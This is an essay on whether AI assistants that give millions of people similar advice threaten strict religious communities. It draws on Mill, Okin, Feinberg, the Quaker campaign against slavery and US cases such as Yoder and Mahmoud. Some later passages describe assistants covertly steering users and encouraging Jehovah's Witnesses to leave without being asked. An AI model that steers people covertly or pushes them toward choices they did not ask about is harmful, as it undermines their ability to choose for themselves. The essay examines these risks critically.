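The best-known argument for protecting unusual ways of life is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Because people make mistakes about how to live, Mill wanted society to allow "different experiments of living" and see how they turned out. He thought few would improve on established practice, but that society would stagnate without those few. He credited Europe's progress to the differences between its nations, classes and individuals, and feared these differences were fading because people "now read the same things, listen to the same things". He would have had the same worry about assistants that give millions of people much the same answers.

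Mill's views only partly support strict communities, though. "He who does anything because it is the custom, makes no choice," he wrote, and he attacked the Calvinist idea that all human goodness consists in obedience. A Hasidic community may be an experiment from society's point of view, but the children in it never chose to take part. Mill's argument better supports an Amish woman who seriously considered leaving and then chose baptism. Outsiders also learn from an experiment only if they can see the results, so a community that used AI to isolate itself would lose much of this defence.

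Other philosophers defend such communities whether or not outsiders learn anything from them. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Chandran Kukathas argues that people may live by their consciences alongside others who agree with them, even in ways that liberals dislike, as long as members are free to leave. William Galston's *Liberal Pluralism* (2002) likewise argues for accommodating groups that do not prize personal autonomy. These arguments give a community grounds to object to force, but not to decline. Kukathas denies that groups have a right to survive. On his view, a government would wrong the Amish by closing their schools, but a company would not wrong them by offering an assistant that Amish adults freely consult.

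Avishai Margalit and Moshe Halbertal argued in a 1994 article that people have a right to their own culture because it gives them their identity. Using Haredim in Israel as an example, they also argued that a liberal state may owe even an illiberal culture help as well as tolerance.

Members who stay can lose a great deal when others leave. Orthodox communal prayer requires ten men. If three men leave a congregation of twelve, the other nine can no longer hold the service, although none of them has changed his mind. This harm does not oblige the three to keep attending a service they no longer believe in, but it gives outsiders a reason not to draw people away carelessly.

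### Quakers and slavery

Sometimes the majority later adopts a minority's norm. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery and took it to their local Quaker meeting, which passed it to higher meetings that declined to act. Many prosperous Quakers owned slaves. In 1738 Quakers disowned Benjamin Lay, one of the fiercest opponents of slavery among them. John Woolman had more success by visiting slaveholding Quakers and reasoning with them in private. In 1758 the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, the main Quaker body in the region, barred members who bought or sold slaves from taking part in church business. In 1776 it told local meetings to disown members who refused to free their slaves. Quakers were nine of the twelve founders of the committee that began Britain's national campaign against the slave trade in 1787, and Parliament banned the trade twenty years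 later.

Strictness probably helped the Quakers. They already refused to swear oaths or fight, so they were used to seeming odd, and their meetings could turn one man's conviction into a rule for all members. From the 1750s they also enforced their other rules more strictly and disowned many members for marrying outsiders. Their moral influence grew even as they lost members, so a study that measured only retention would have shown a decline.

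An assistant trained on the writing of 1750 would probably have treated slavery as an ordinary part of commerce, and a young Quaker who consulted it might have concluded that Woolman, who opposed slavery, was a crank. This is a strong reason to worry about assistants that give everyone the same default views, but it supports protecting only minorities whose norms deserve to spread, and nobody knows in advance which those are. The polygamous sect led by Warren Jeffs also had norms that most Americans reject, including marrying girls to much older men. Lay and Woolman were themselves a minority among Quakers, and defending the authority of Quaker leaders in 1738 would have meant defending slaveholders.

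Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there are a hundred minority moral communities, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of holding a norm that everyone else will one day be glad to adopt. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 percent. Losing one community lowers that chance by about a quarter of a percentage point, while losing fifty lowers it to 64 percent. The argument therefore gives outsiders little reason to save any particular community, but a good reason to avoid anything that weakens many of them at once, as a default shared by all the main assistants might. Outsiders would still have to weigh that reason against any harm the communities do to their own members.

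### Members who might gain

Susan Moller Okin argued in her 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* that some women might be better off if the culture they were born into died out or, preferably, changed. She thought defenders of group rights overlook differences of power within groups. Many of a traditional culture's most important norms concern marriage, sex and housework, so they affect women most, in the home, where outsiders do not see it. The leaders who speak for the group are usually older men.

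In a 2002 article she examined the right to leave. Girls in such groups often get less schooling than boys and marry younger, so the members with the most reason to leave may be the least able to. Leaving is also a poor remedy for a woman who loves her community but objects to one of its rules, for a gay yeshiva student, or for a child whose abuser is a respected man.

Critics replied that Okin gave too little weight to religious women who value their way of life. That is a good objection to a government that wants to forbid that way of life, but it has less force against an assistant that gives private advice, since a contented woman can ignore the advice or never ask for it.

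In a 1980 essay, Joel Feinberg described rights that adults hold in trust for a child until she is old enough to use them. A four-year-old cannot choose a career, but adults can violate her right to choose one later by making sure that she never can. Feinberg called such rights, taken together, the child's *right to an open future*. He worried that schooling designed to fit a child for only one way of life permanently closes off the others.

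But every upbringing closes some futures. Outsiders hardly ever join the Amish, so an ordinary American childhood seems to largely rule out an Amish life. The two cases differ because few other Americans want to become Amish, while an Amish man of 25 may badly want to be a doctor and lack the schooling. Feinberg's principle is more convincing if it requires only that children learn enough to be able to live outside their community, rather than that every option be kept open.

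Galston accepts something like that minimum. He thinks members are free to leave only if they know about other ways of life, can assess them, have not been brainwashed, and have the skills to live elsewhere. Malki, the young woman who left her Hasidic community, had a legal right to go but at first lacked the knowledge to use it. An assistant could give someone in her position much of that knowledge.

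### Information from an adviser with its own leanings

Defenders of strict communities can reply that an assistant not only supplies knowledge but also chooses which facts to mention and what tone to use. Experiments with biased writing tools have shown that people can absorb a slant without noticing it. A young woman might read a lot about wages and universities outside her community and nothing about how much some people who leave miss their sisters. She would then have a misleading picture even if everything she read was true.

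Parents and rabbis select facts too. They start earlier, and a child cannot switch parents. But a daughter usually knows that her father wants her to stay in the community, so she can allow for that, and he will have to live with the results of his advice. She probably doesn't know which way an assistant leans, and its developers may not know either. A popular assistant's bias could also affect millions of people rather than one family. These are good reasons to want developers to find and disclose such leanings, but weaker reasons to keep assistants away from adults, because someone with one biased adviser is usually better off with a second.

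### How US courts have weighed parents' claims

American courts have had to decide how much outside influence parents may refuse on their children's behalf. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), three Amish fathers refused to send their children to school after eighth grade, although state law required attendance until 16. The Supreme Court held that the First and Fourteenth Amendments barred Wisconsin from making them send the children to formal high school. It found that high school would expose the children to worldly values and separate them from their community during adolescence. It also stressed the long Amish record of self-sufficiency, and said that probably few other religious groups could make such a case.

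Justice William Douglas partly dissented because he thought the children's own wishes should count. Frieda Yoder had testified that she agreed with her father, so Douglas accepted the exemption in her case, but he wanted a court to hear the other two children. He warned that a child whose education was cut short might have a life "stunted and deformed" (University of South Carolina, *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, condensed version of the case). Justice Potter Stewart replied that nothing in the record showed that the children's beliefs differed from their parents' (Morgan, 1986, *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*). Justice Byron White, who agreed with the result, pointed out that many Amish children leave and have to make their way in the larger world, a point the Geauga County records support.

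The Supreme Court's *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025) extended the principle to particular lessons. Montgomery County, Maryland, had introduced storybooks with gay and transgender characters into its elementary schools. It first let parents withdraw their children from lessons that used the books, but later stopped allowing this. The Court ruled 6-3 that the parents who sued were likely to win and were entitled to a preliminary injunction. While the case continues, the school board must tell them in advance when it will use these or similar books and let their children be absent. The Court did not order the board to remove the books.

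Under *Mahmoud*, a court asks whether teaching "substantially interferes" with a child's religious development or seriously threatens to undermine the beliefs that parents want to pass on. The answer depends partly on the child's age and on whether the school presents the material neutrally or presses children to conform. The majority noted that the school board had suggested teachers answer one common remark about gender with "That comment is hurtful." Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent argued that mere exposure to an idea does not stop anyone from practising a religion, and that public schools cannot function if parents have a right to withdraw their children from every lesson that conflicts with their beliefs.

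Lower courts have since set a limit. In *Miller v. McDonald* (2026), Amish parents and schools challenged New York's vaccination requirement for schoolchildren after the state fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000. The Second Circuit reconsidered the case in light of *Mahmoud* and still ruled against them. It accepted that the burden might be serious but found it different in kind from the one in *Mahmoud*, because the vaccination law does not affect what anyone teaches the children.

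These constitutional rules bind governments, not companies. Parents could probably use *Mahmoud* against a public school that made seven-year-olds discuss marriage with an assistant that corrected their religious views, but they could not use it against the developer of an assistant that their daughter consults at home. The rulings also don't give a community any say over what its adult members read. But the Court's distinction between presenting an idea and pressing a child to accept it would be useful to developers too.

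### Four ways a community might shrink

Which side has grounds for complaint depends on how people come to leave or stop observing. In the simplest case, members learn true facts. For example, a Hasidic woman discovers that most outsiders are ordinary people, or a yeshiva student reads the evidence for the age of the universe. If the members are adults, Kukathas and Galston have no reason to object, and Mill would welcome it. If the member is a nine-year-old, parents can reasonably object to the timing. The community may still lose something valuable, but it has a weak claim to protection from the truth if its way of life depends on adults believing something false about their neighbours.

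Members may instead get help leaving, such as with a job application or finding a flat. Okin would welcome this, and so should Kukathas, because he justifies a community's power over its members by their freedom to leave. Leaders can fairly complain if an assistant encourages members to leave when nobody asked it to, and the conversion audit's results for Jehovah's Witnesses suggest that this can happen. An assistant should be as willing to help a woman make peace with her mother and stay as it is to help another find a flat.

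Everyone should object if an assistant steers members without their noticing. Covert steering conflicts with Mill's aim that people choose their own lives and with Okin's aim that women have more control over theirs. Someone who cares only about results might accept covert steering that freed women from bad marriages, but would then have no principled objection if another company steered women back into them. Religious leaders who complain about steering have to accept the same standard for their own assistants, because a community chatbot that quietly leaves out evidence its users would want to see is also steering them.

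Drift through convenience is the hardest case, because nobody persuades anyone. A man might ask an assistant about Jewish law because it is available at midnight, and after two years hardly know his rabbi. Kukathas would find no wrong in this. Yet the man and all his neighbours might regret it if each saved a little time but together they lost a study group that none of them wanted to end. That is a good argument for letting communities make rules for their own adult members, as the Amish did with the black-box phone. Drift would not necessarily help critics of strict communities either, because convenience does not single out harmful norms and could end the habit of visiting the sick long before it gave a wife more say in her marriage.

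In practice these causes mix. One rough test is to tell people afterwards exactly how an assistant influenced them and ask whether they would still make the same choice. Someone who learned a fact will usually say yes, while someone steered by an assistant may feel cheated. The test is imperfect because people tend to approve of whatever life they have settled into, though this applies equally to those who stayed and those who left.

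### Whether an assistant can be neutral

An assistant cannot be neutral in its effects. Explaining how to rent a flat makes it easier for someone to leave their community, and refusing to explain makes them more likely to stay. The assistant can be more neutral in its aims, by not trying to produce either outcome, and in how it treats people. Testers could compare its answers to a Hasidic woman drawn to secular life and a secular woman drawn to Hasidic life. In both cases, it should mention the serious drawbacks of the move and suggest people to talk to on both sides, such as a rabbi and someone who has left.

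An assistant that treated the two women equally would still give them different answers, because they face different risks. The Hasidic woman may lose her children's company, and the secular woman may find it hard to leave again once she has married. Age also matters, because helping a 30-year-old keep a secret from her parents respects her privacy, while helping a ten-year-old do so takes a side between child and parents.

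Suppose an Amish 19-year-old asks an assistant whether he should be baptised this autumn. Any honest answer would have to mention that the church shuns only people who leave after baptism, which he probably already knows. That fact gives him a reason to wait, and by the following autumn he might have left.
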